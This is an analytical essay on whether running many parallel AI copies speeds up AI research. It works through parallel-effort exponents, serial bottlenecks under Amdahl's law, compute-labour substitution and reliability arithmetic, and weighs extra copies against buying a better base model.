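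In reply to the distinction between speed and intelligence, Understanding AI points out that faster AI research can lead to more capable models. If many copies find a better training method in a month instead of a year, they make the next model smarter without becoming any smarter themselves. This seems right to me, but it assumes that today's copies could have found the method eventually, and Naam's doubts are mostly about discoveries they wouldn't make at all.

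Some people expect λ itself to be higher for AI research. Understanding AI argues that AI research resembles the long, checkable tasks on which teams helped most in the Microsoft and Berkeley experiments. Clark expects greater returns as researchers learn to coordinate agents. Better coordination would reduce duplicated work and lost messages but would not shorten chains of steps like those in Chai's networks.

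Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at, where great persistence uncovers many results that were within reach all along. If most progress in AI comes from thousands of such small improvements, copies can look for them in parallel, and a swarm's weakness at rare conceptual breakthroughs matters less. Whether most progress does come this way is probably the most important open question between the two sides, and benchmark measurements can't settle it.

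Brown doesn't think parallel agents will speed up AI research a hundredfold soon, though he doesn't rule out threefold. If the exponent for research progress were 0.5 to 0.7, a threefold increase would take about 5 to 9 times as many copies, and a hundredfold increase would take 720 to 10,000 times as many. A company could run 5 to 9 times as many copies by buying more chips and making its model cheaper to run.

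Noah Smith, whose blog published Naam's essay, questions how much any of this matters while the underlying models keep improving at a steady and impressive rate. That is a fair point, but a laboratory choosing between copies and a better model needs to know what the copies would add before it can compare the two.

### Applying λ = 0.5 to 0.7 to the laboratory

If Ord's range holds at 10,000 copies, their combined effort would equal between 10,000^0.5 = 100 and 10,000^0.7 ≈ 630 times that of one copy. Each copy would contribute, on average, 1% to 6% of what it would contribute alone. Doubling the number of copies to 20,000 would multiply their combined effort by 2^0.5 to 2^0.7, an increase of 41% to 62%.

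Running the swarm can still be worthwhile when time is short, because one copy would need between 2 and 12 years to do the swarm's work of a week, assuming it could keep track of the project for that long. When there is no deadline, the swarm is very inefficient, since it uses far more compute than one copy would for the same work.

Dividing the copies among several problems gives more total effort. With 1,000 teams of ten, each team is worth 3.2 to 5 copies, so together they are worth 3,200 to 5,000. The laboratory should put all its copies on one problem only if solving it quickly is worth much more than progress on the other 999.

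The gain of 41% to 62% is measured in equivalent tokens. If a copy with ten times the tokens produces twice as many useful results, doubling the number of copies raises research output by only 11% to 16%.

Extrapolating Ord's figures to 10,000 copies is unsafe even before that conversion, because the detailed comparison involves only four agents. Ord's "about twice" as many tokens could plausibly mean anything from 1.8 to 2.2 times. At 1.8 times, λ is 0.58 and the effort of 10,000 copies is about 200 times that of one copy. At 2.2 times, λ is 0.43 and the effort is about 53 times that of one copy. This uncertainty hardly matters for four agents, but it changes the estimate for 10,000 copies by a factor of about four.

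λ is also unlikely to stay the same. In the flag experiment, groups of 64 and 128 agents were less accurate than groups of 16, which means a negative λ over that range. In Chai's networks, it falls to zero once every available step has an agent. A 33-fold gain from 10,000 copies corresponds to an average λ of 0.38, but the second 10,000 add nothing at all. Even a gentler decline would matter. If λ were 0.5 up to 100 copies and 0.3 beyond that, 10,000 copies would be worth about 40 times one copy's effort instead of 100, and doubling them would add 23%.

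For the laboratory's planned purchase, the average matters less than the gain from going from 10,000 to 20,000 copies. The laboratory can learn something about this gain without buying chips by giving comparable problems to swarms of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 copies and timing how long each takes to reach the same result. If half the swarm takes 1.41 times as long, λ is 0.5 at that size. If it takes only 1.1 times as long, λ is 0.14, and another doubling would probably save even less time. As long as λ is below 1, the smaller swarms also use fewer agent-hours than the full one, so the comparison costs less than repeating the original run.

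## Finding the steps that more copies cannot speed up

At λ = 0.5, the laboratory's 10,000 copies provide about 100 times the effort of one copy, but an eight-day training run still takes eight days. To estimate how much sooner a project will finish, the laboratory has to find the steps whose length doesn't depend on the number of copies.

### Listing the steps of a project

Suppose that the project is to find a better way to train a language model. The times are illustrative:

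| Step | Has to wait for | Time with one copy | Do more copies shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study earlier results and propose changes | Nothing | 60 days | Yes |
| Write and debug the code | Proposals | 80 days | Yes |
| First round of small training runs | Code | 1 day | No |
| Analyse the results and revise the method | First round | 30 days | Yes |
| Second round of small training runs | Revised method | 1 day | No |
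| Full-size training run | Second round | 8 days | No |
| Check and document the result | Full-size run | 20 days | Yes |

A step is *serial* if extra copies can't shorten it. Almost every step has to wait for another, but that alone doesn't make it serial. Coding has to wait for the proposals, but once they exist, a hundred copies can write code for a hundred of them. The three rounds of training are serial, and they take 10 of the 200 days, or 5%.

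Some serial steps get shorter if the laboratory buys equipment. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system in which each of several AI agents tests its own ideas on its own robot and copies successful methods from the others. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time it took to find a reliable way to do a task. Equipment helps less when each result depends on the one before. Trammell points out that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

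In biology, many of the delays come from institutions. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics approval for research on people and animals, biosafety approval for work on pathogens, and legal agreements to share data and materials, each of which takes many months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, however, that an enormous increase in cognitive labour would often bring dramatic progress even in fields that depend on physical experiments. Both can be right, since researchers who can't shorten a trial may still be able to design a more informative one.

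### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part of a program limits how much faster it can run on many processors. The same arithmetic applies to research. Let s be the serial share of the time that one copy would need, and let k be the factor by which extra copies speed up the rest. A project that took 1 unit of time now takes s + (1 − s)/k, so:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

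For the project in the table, s = 0.05. If λ = 0.5 for the work that copies can divide, the results are:

- With 10,000 copies, k = 100. The project takes 10 + 190/100 = 11.9 days and is 16.8 times as fast as with one copy.
- With 20,000 copies, k = 141. The project takes 11.3 days and is 17.6 times as fast.
- With unlimited copies, it would take 10 days and be 20 times as fast.

Adding a second 10,000 copies saves about 13 hours. If the laboratory instead keeps its 10,000 copies and halves the length of the serial steps, the project takes 6.9 days and is 29 times as fast.

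The 5% serial share in the formula is a share of the time that one copy would need. It is easy to use the wrong share, because a laboratory that times the same project with 10,000 copies will find that the serial steps take 10 of 11.9 days, or 84%. That figure is also correct, but it applies to the speed-up from increasing the number of copies beyond 10,000. Doubling the copies speeds up the remaining 16% by a factor of 1.41, which makes the whole project about 5% faster.

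Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, so it can understate what extra copies add to total research output. While one project's training run is in progress, the copies can work on another project. The laboratory can finish more projects a month this way without finishing any single project sooner, provided it has enough chips for several full-size runs at once. This doesn't help when each project needs the results of the one before it.

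### Trammell's ceiling on usable effort

Trammell illustrates his objection to a constant λ with a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such aids *parallelization technology* and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example from AI.

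In his model, a project can use only the smaller of two quantities:

usable effort = min(raw effort, capacity to divide and recombine the work)

Suppose the illustrative laboratory can use at most 15,000 copies. Doubling the number of copies from 10,000 to 20,000 then raises its usable effort by only 50%. At λ = 0.5, progress becomes 22% faster instead of 41%, and further copies add nothing until the laboratory finds better ways to organise them.

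The limit could be less abrupt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the idea that AI researchers would take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving each further group with tasks that are harder to divide. λ would then fall gradually as the population grew.

Past data may not reveal such a ceiling. Trammell believes that the capacity to organise research has usually kept pace with the number of researchers, so the shortage of researchers limited progress more. If he is right, economists could have measured a steady λ for decades without seeing the ceiling. They could not use the same history to estimate where it is.

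The ceiling matters most for forecasts in which better software lets the same chips run more copies, which then improve the software further. Standard models predict an explosion if this loop is strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. If the capacity grows at least as fast as research effort, the standard prediction still holds.
2. If it grows faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
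3. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

He does not claim to know which case applies, and he still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

Trammell also says that AI copies may be easier to organise than people, because they share weights, contexts and logs, and presumably won't leave to start competing companies. He expects that fine-tuning could eventually make them more varied than human teams, because neural networks are easier to change than brains. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in capacity. Any further increase would itself require research, and the same limits would apply to how many copies could usefully work on it.

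Extra chips can't remove the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once. There are too many, so researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that could store them all.

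### Tests with growing numbers of agents

Trammell proposes an experiment that gives increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the diminishing returns to parallel effort from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. The experiment would show when extra agents start repeating work or interfering with each other, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

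The closest published test comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran up to 100 agents for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up GPU programs and formalising a mathematical proof. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, they found:

- *Independent agents* levelled off early. On every task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved.
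- *One large team* with a shared forum, which Wang and colleagues tried on four tasks, scored lower with 100 agents than with 64 on all of them.
- *Ten teams of ten* beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%.

The point at which extra agents stop helping therefore depends on how they are organised, as Trammell expects. Wang and colleagues explain the advantage of small teams with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d, the expected best of N attempts is m + d × a, where a is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best score is therefore about 82 from 100 agents working alone and 92 from ten teams of ten. One team of 100 gets only one attempt,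 so it would need an average score of 92 to match the ten teams.

On the same task, two agents working together for 6 hours did better than one working for 12. A single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 in the second 6 hours. By Ord's measure, which compares a group with one agent working longer, λ for these two agents was above 1. So a high λ can mean that a single agent makes poor use of extra time.

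These tasks had automatic scores, which real research often lacks. Each agent also had its own sandbox (an isolated working environment), whereas a laboratory's copies have to share the chips that run its experiments.

Small experiments on training problems give mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents achieved an average best score 21% higher than a single agent's on one optimisation problem, but did no better than a single agent on nanochat-autoresearch, where agents try to improve a program that trains a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that three agent teams, working on architecture, optimiser and training schedule, did better than a single agent on nanochat training. But it compares them after equal numbers of experiments, which is a fair test of their ideas but doesn't show how much time the teams saved.

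The paper behind Trammell's essay also suggests studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. Different teams could have found two improvements at the same time if they work independently, but researchers probably had to find them in order if the second works only after the first. In an April analysis, METR (2026) attributed a 31-fold speed-up in NanoGPT training to three factors that multiply together: ideas imported from elsewhere (6.7-fold), adapted ideas (3.0-fold) and newly invented ones (1.6-fold). The imported ideas already existed, so many agents could probably have tested them at once, but an idea's origin doesn't show whether it depended on another.

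### The limit from experiment compute

Copies that have plenty of ideas may still have to wait for chips to test them. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs in the cloud, gave 16 GPUs to one agent trying to improve a small model's training program. The agent reached its best result in about 8 hours, compared with about 72 hours in a simulation of the same search with one experiment at a time. The company has a commercial interest in this result and didn't run the slower search. Still, a ninefold speedup without more agents suggests that having only one GPU had limited the agent's progress.

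Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how many chips a few agents can use. Over two weeks, the company let two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, try to reduce the number of steps needed to train NanoGPT to a fixed standard. They cut the number from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930 after about 10,000 training runs. The runs took around 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, equivalent to about 42 chips in constant use, or 21 per agent.

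At that rate, 10,000 copies would need about 210,000 chips for their experiments. Dean's forecast of how a leading company will divide its compute in late 2027 implies that a laboratory running its copies on 1,000 chips would have about 5,800 for experiments, enough for about 280 such agents. The agents in Prime Intellect's experiment ran on idle chips and had little reason to use them sparingly, and many research tasks need no training runs. Even so, experiment compute could become scarce well before the laboratory has 10,000 copies.

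### How far thinking can replace experiments

When experiment compute is scarce, copies can spend more time deciding which experiments to run. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose hiring a researcher becomes twice as expensive relative to renting a chip. If companies respond by using twice as many chips per researcher, σ = 1. If they use four times as many, σ = 2, and if they don't change the ratio, σ = 0.

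Economists often combine the two inputs as follows, where K is experiment compute, L is research labour and F is the resulting research effort:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The two halves give both inputs equal weight, which is an illustrative choice. At σ = 1, where the formula doesn't work directly, F is the square root of K × L. If K, L and F all start at 1 and the laboratory adds copies without adding experiment chips, F becomes:

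| σ | Twice the copies | 100 times the copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, the two inputs are *complements*, and research effort has a ceiling that only more experiment compute can raise. If σ is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and enough copies can make up for a shortage of chips. Doubling the number of copies once gives similar results whether σ is 0.5 or 2, so a laboratory could get good results from a doubling and still be close to a ceiling.

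### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each for one company in one year, they compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute.

They interpreted the data in two ways:

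- *Counting all research compute.* Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.
- *Counting experiments close to the size of the largest models.* They divided research compute by the compute used for training, because experiments have to grow along with the models. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that labour and experiments are almost perfect complements.

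With equal weights, the first estimate implies that doubling the copies raises research effort by 47%, while σ = 0 implies no gain. Whitfill and Wu conclude that AI research could plausibly accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips if the first interpretation is right, but probably not if the second is.

We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second approach divides research compute by training compute, so under this assumption the number of large experiments is the same every year. The estimate near zero then mostly reflects how little the number of employees changed with relative prices after accounting for training compute. The employee numbers also include people who don't do research.

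The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all their checks, but 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. The second estimate stayed near or below zero.

Their model also applies λ to labour and compute combined. The estimate that 20,000 copies make progress 41% faster than 10,000 at λ = 0.5 therefore holds only if the laboratory also doubles its experiment compute. If it doubles only the copies, progress at σ = 1 with equal weights speeds up by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 19%.

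In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running models. Several years of these figures would replace the assumed one-third.

### Getting more out of the same chips

One reply to the compute objection is that copies can run smaller experiments. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects swarms of agents to tune small models and try the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, the laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would have used for one. Whitfill and Wu include this saving in their model and show that a fixed saving does not remove the bottleneck. A thousandfold saving would be very large, but to remove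 the bottleneck, the copies would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu also note that a method that works for GPT-2 may be bad for GPT-4, which a small experiment could miss.

*More efficient training* also lets the laboratory run more experiments on the same compute budget. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the laboratory can do twice as many experiments of that quality. But it will probably also use the method to train a better model with its full budget. If experiments have to scale up with that model to stay useful, each one takes as much compute as before, and the laboratory can't run any more of them. This reply therefore depends on whether experiments at the old, smaller scale remain informative.

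The most promising reply may be that copies could choose experiments better. If one experiment in 20 leads to a useful result, copies that raise this to one in ten would double the results from the same chips. However, success rates can't rise above 100%, and present agents don't seem to choose especially well. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of agents that converged on one body of training data, and cites an analysis in which agents rarely changed strategy between consecutive training attempts. In a July analysis, METR (2026) wrote that agents tend to outperform people on small research budgets and underperform them on large ones. Extra copies with the same habits would be unlikely to choose better.

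### Finding out which limit applies

A laboratory can find out what is holding it back by trying four changes on comparable projects:

1. Add copies, and keep the experiment chips the same.
2. Add experiment chips, and keep the copies the same.
3. Shorten one serial step, for example by replacing the full-size training run with a smaller one.
4. Add copies and experiment chips together.

The test should measure the time to reach a given result, because the number of experiments can rise without any increase in useful findings. The fourth trial, which adds both copies and chips, is necessary because the two may be complements. If adding either one alone does little but adding both helps a lot, the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is probably low.

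The laboratory can use the list of steps to predict how much time each trial should save, then compare the predictions with the results. In the illustrative project, adding 25% more copies should save about 0.2 days, while cutting the full-size run from eight days to six should save two days. If the extra copies save much more than 0.2 days, either λ is higher than 0.5 or someone has marked as serial a step that more copies can shorten. The laboratory can also do the first two trials more cheaply by taking away a quarter of the copies or chips, instead of buying more, and measuring how much longer the work takes.

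A laboratory can use records of idle time to choose which trial to do first. *ENPIRE* measures the share of research time that the robots spend running experiments and the share that the GPUs are in use. If experiment chips are always busy and copies are queuing for them, the laboratory should try adding chips. If the chips are often idle while the copies are busy, more copies may help. If both are idle, they are probably waiting for a serial step, such as a person's approval. The laboratory also has to check what the busy chips are doing, because if a hundred copies are all testing the same idea, adding chips can shorten the queue without speeding up the research.

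## Valuing a better base model in extra copies

The example training project takes 11.9 days with 10,000 copies, and another 10,000 would shorten it by about 13 hours. A better base model could save more time than that or less, depending on which part of the work it improves.

### What a better model changes

A model that does the same work with half the compute is worth another 10,000 copies, with the same parallel penalty.

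The penalty mostly doesn't apply to making copies faster. If each copy thinks and writes twice as fast, the work that copies can divide takes half as long, whatever λ is. The training runs in the illustrative project still take 10 days, but the doubled speed saves nearly 23 hours, as much as going from 10,000 to 40,000 copies at λ = 0.5.

A model that fails less often is worth exactly two copies of the old model if it finishes twice as many short, separate tasks. On long tasks, a small drop in the error rate can be worth far more than two copies.

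Better coordination can raise λ. Suppose copies of the new model write clearer messages and repeat less of each other's work, raising λ from 0.50 to 0.55. The effort of 10,000 copies then rises from 100 to 158 times that of one copy. Matching that at the old λ would take about 25,000 copies. For a team of ten copies, the same change in λ raises effort by only 12%.

Better research taste makes each experiment more useful, even when the experiment chips are already fully used. In the illustrative project, a model that designed the first round of small training runs well enough to make the second unnecessary would save about 1.3 days.

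### Two formulas for quality

Let q be the quality of each copy, with q = 1 for the present model. There are two simple ways to add it to the estimate:

- *Quality counts as copies:* output = (qN)^λ. Doubling q has the same effect as doubling N.
- *Quality multiplies the group's output:* output = qN^λ. Doubling q doubles output. To double output with copies alone, the laboratory has to multiply their number by some k for which k^λ = 2, so k = 2^(1/λ). That is 4 times the copies at λ = 0.5 and 2.7 times at λ = 0.7.

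In general, an improvement that multiplies q by m is worth m times the copies under the first formula and m^(1/λ) times under the second. For the laboratory's 10,000 copies, the better model is worth as much as having this many old ones:

| Quality multiplied by | Counts as copies | Multiplies output, λ = 0.7 | Multiplies output, λ = 0.5 | Multiplies output, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 11,500 | 12,100 | 16,100 |
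| 1.5 | 15,000 | 17,800 | 22,500 | 75,900 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 26,900 | 40,000 | 320,000 |

The first formula applies to improvements that let each copy do more of the same work. If every copy reads papers twice as fast but they all find the same ones, much of the extra reading is wasted, just as it would be with twice as many copies. The second formula applies to improvements that make the group's work more valuable, such as choosing a better question for everyone to work on. Most improvements probably do some of both.

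An analyst can easily apply the parallel penalty twice by mistake. If a laboratory finds that a new model makes a whole group of copies 1.5 times as productive, that figure already reflects any loss from duplicated work, so it belongs in the second formula. The first formula, at λ = 0.5, would wrongly shrink the 50% gain to 22%.

### When the better model pays for itself

A given improvement in the base model adds more output when the laboratory runs more copies. If λ = 0.5 and quality multiplies output, a 50% improvement in quality adds 0.5 units of output for one copy, 5 units for 100 copies and 50 units for 10,000, where one unit is the output of one old copy. The laboratory pays the development cost once, however many copies it runs. To get the same gain from extra copies, it would have to buy 1.25 new copies for every existing one, so the cost of the extra copies rises in proportion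 to N.

A better model often costs more to run as well. Let B be the yearly cost of running the present copies, h the factor by which the new model raises the cost of each copy, and d its development cost divided by the number of years the laboratory will use it. The laboratory can spend B + d a year in two ways:

1. It can buy more old copies. Their number grows by a factor of 1 + d/B, and output by (1 + d/B)^λ.
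2. It can develop the better model and run N/h copies of it. Output is then m/h^λ times the present level.

The two options are equal when d = B × (m^(1/λ)/h − 1). Developing the model is the better choice if it costs less than this amount. If higher quality is treated as equivalent to more copies, the limit is B × (m/h − 1).

Suppose that each of the laboratory's 1,000 chips costs $20,000 a year, so B is $20 million. For an improvement of 50%, the most it should spend on development per year of use is:

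| Cost of running each copy | Counts as copies | Multiplies output, λ = 0.7 | Multiplies output, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $10 million | $15.7 million | $25 million |
| 1.5 times as high | Nothing | $3.8 million | $10 million |
| Twice as high | Not worth running | Not worth running | $2.5 million |

A low λ makes expensive models more attractive, because the laboratory loses little output by running fewer copies. At λ = 0.5, halving the number of copies reduces output by only 29%.

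The limit is proportional to the number of copies. If it is $10 million for 10,000 copies, it is $100,000 for 100 copies and $1 billion for a million. If a newer model replaces this one after six months, the laboratory with 10,000 copies can afford only $5 million in total. That could pay for further training of an existing model, but a frontier model costs far more to develop. A company with only 10,000 research copies would need paying customers to share the cost. The calculation also leaves out any experiments the company has to give up because training the new model uses the chips.

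### Reliability on long tasks

Suppose a task has 500 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7% of its attempts. At 99.5%, it finishes 8.2%. With one attempt each, 10,000 copies of the better model would complete about 816 such tasks, and the old model would need about 124,000 copies to match that. Halving the rate of mistakes therefore has the same effect as making about twelve times as many independent attempts.

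The length of the task makes a large difference:

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step | Attempts the improvement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 1.7 times |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 154 times |

These figures assume that copies can't find and fix their mistakes. If a reliable test can check the work after every 50 steps, a copy has to redo only the part that failed. The old model then needs about 1.65 attempts at each part and the new one about 1.28, so the old model needs only 1.3 times as many attempts as the new one. A laboratory that can test intermediate results should probably build those tests before it pays for a more reliable model.

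If no one can test even the final result, extra attempts can't replace reliability, because a finished result from the old model is still right only 0.7% of the time.

### Stronger models against more attempts

The best public comparison of models on unsolved problems is *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). It gave five models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular and that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof assistant Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

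A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the models had equal budgets, so the comparison already accounts for Astra's higher running cost. Astra's two solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or a different setup:

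| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts raised the number of solved problems from two to five. But spending rose from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000, so the average cost of a solved problem went from about $10,000 to $44,000. Of the other 63 problems, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and none of those succeeded. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the results of these extra runs are not a benchmark score, because the budgets and the number of attempts varied.

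Astra did better on problems 74 and 126, but the results don't show how many attempts by an older model would have matched it. The four other models made a total of eight attempts at these two problems. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all eight would fail only 0.4% of the time. With a 10% chance, all eight would fail 43% of the time, and 20 or 30 attempts by an older model could match one by Astra. If the chance was practically zero, no realistic number of attempts would be enough. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts only with Astra, so we can't tell what the older models' chance of success was.

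Some of Astra's advantage may also come from being better at writing formal proofs. The older models could have found a correct argument but failed to express it in Lean, which can be an enormous job. According to Epoch AI, an 18-page solution to another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised.

According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by the end of October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Without runs of different models on the same computing budget, we can't tell how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from more computing.

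Scores on easier problems predict results on harder ones poorly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, versus about 75% for GPT-5.5. Yet Fable 5 solved no more of the Erdős problems than GPT-5.5 did. In the Llama experiments, by contrast, the weaker model caught up with the stronger one after 10,000 attempts at competition problems.

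First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had expert reviewers grade answers to ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra with much more compute, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. A system built on Kimi K3, a weaker open-weight model, solved none, even though it cost about $2,000, or about 55 times as much as Astra alone.

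The test was small, and the systems differed in more than their base models. The test also had no automatic proof checker to pick out a rare correct answer from the weaker model. Still, the gap is hard to explain by scaffolding alone, since Astra did well with hardly any scaffolding.

Claims that only a new model could have solved a problem deserve caution. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, describes an earlier case in which an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős. A mathematician then got a publicly available model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the result. The essay argues that a new model's success is weak evidence of greater ability unless someone shows that older models fail. Similarly, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Sol and Fable could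 prove one of Astra's ten new results in an ordinary chat.

In both cases, the older models had an advantage because someone knew which problem to give them. A laboratory looking for new results also has to pay for work on problems it fails to solve. The tokens for Astra's ten solutions would have cost only about $2,000, but OpenAI also tried other major problems without success, and a fair exchange rate has to include the cost of those attempts.

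### Research taste in forecasting models

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind AI 2027, distinguishes research taste, which here includes learning from results, from coding ability, which lets a company carry out experiments faster. The forecasters expect improvements in taste to be the main driver if AI research starts to accelerate itself, because extra coding helps less and less once compute for experiments is scarce.

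The model multiplies taste by the rate of experiments, so it uses the second formula for this part of quality. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and gives coding labour a parallel exponent of 0.5. If coding were the only thing limiting experiments, a 3.7-fold gain in taste would be worth about 14 times as many coding copies. With a limited supply of experiment chips, it is worth more than that. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to 201-fold, and at the low end no number of coding copies could match the gain in taste, because a 2-fold speed-up is smaller than a 3.7-fold gain.

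These figures rest on little evidence. The 3.7-fold jump covers about three standard deviations, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. A survey of 12 people suggested that this factor stays roughly constant between median and top researchers. Extending it to nine standard deviations implies taste nearly 50 times the human median, but nobody has observed a researcher like that. The model slows the growth of taste as taste approaches an assumed limit.

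A laboratory may be able to improve research taste without replacing its base model. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Weston, Foerster and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank an AI agent's proposed experiments before any of them ran, because the agent could propose far more experiments than it could run. When some tests take days of GPU time, choosing experiments better saves compute, whereas extra copies would only compete for it.

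### Can quality be counted as copies at all?

Tom Davidson's model of a software intelligence explosion converts gains in quality into an equivalent increase in the number of copies. In his illustration, researchers who are one standard deviation better make progress 1.5 times as fast, the same speedup as tripling the number of ordinary researchers would give. He therefore counts each standard deviation of improvement as a threefold increase in number.

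A reader of the forecast objected that the most capable AI systems might make advances in a month that no number of people working in parallel could match. For instance, someone who had read and understood the whole internet would approach a field from a new direction and find easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. The record of how hard ideas have become for human researchers to find would then be a poor guide to how hard they are for that person to find.

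Davidson largely agrees. He thinks that most of the progress would come from higher quality, and accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could equal an exceptional one. If a genius makes progress ten times as fast, Davidson's conversion counts this as roughly 500 times as many researchers, but he doesn't claim that hiring 500 times as many people would speed up progress as much. His model unrealistically assumes that quality can be converted into copies and that adding copies keeps helping without limit. He hopes that these errors roughly cancel out.

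This is a reasonable defence of the conversion as bookkeeping. It doesn't help a laboratory choose between real copies and a better model, because the laboratory would have to run the extra copies and would face every limit on them.

The size of the conversion is also uncertain. Davidson's preferred inputs imply that training with ten times the *effective compute* makes research four times as fast. (Effective compute is the amount older training methods would need to reach the same performance, so better algorithms increase it too.) When he recalculated the speedup from a survey of researchers and a different estimate of how skill grows with compute, he got 2.2 times. He noted that the lower figure would make doubling effective training compute less useful than doubling the number of copies, which seemed wrong to him.

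With the exponent from his illustration, about 0.37, doubling effective training compute is worth as much as running 3.1 times as many copies under the first estimate and 1.9 times as many under the second. This difference could reverse a laboratory's choice between a better base model and extra copies if the two cost the same.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides the gains instead of converting them all into copies. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could provide about 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 standard deviations of skill, all at once. After a million-fold increase, the population changes as follows:

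| | When AI fully automates AI research | After a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
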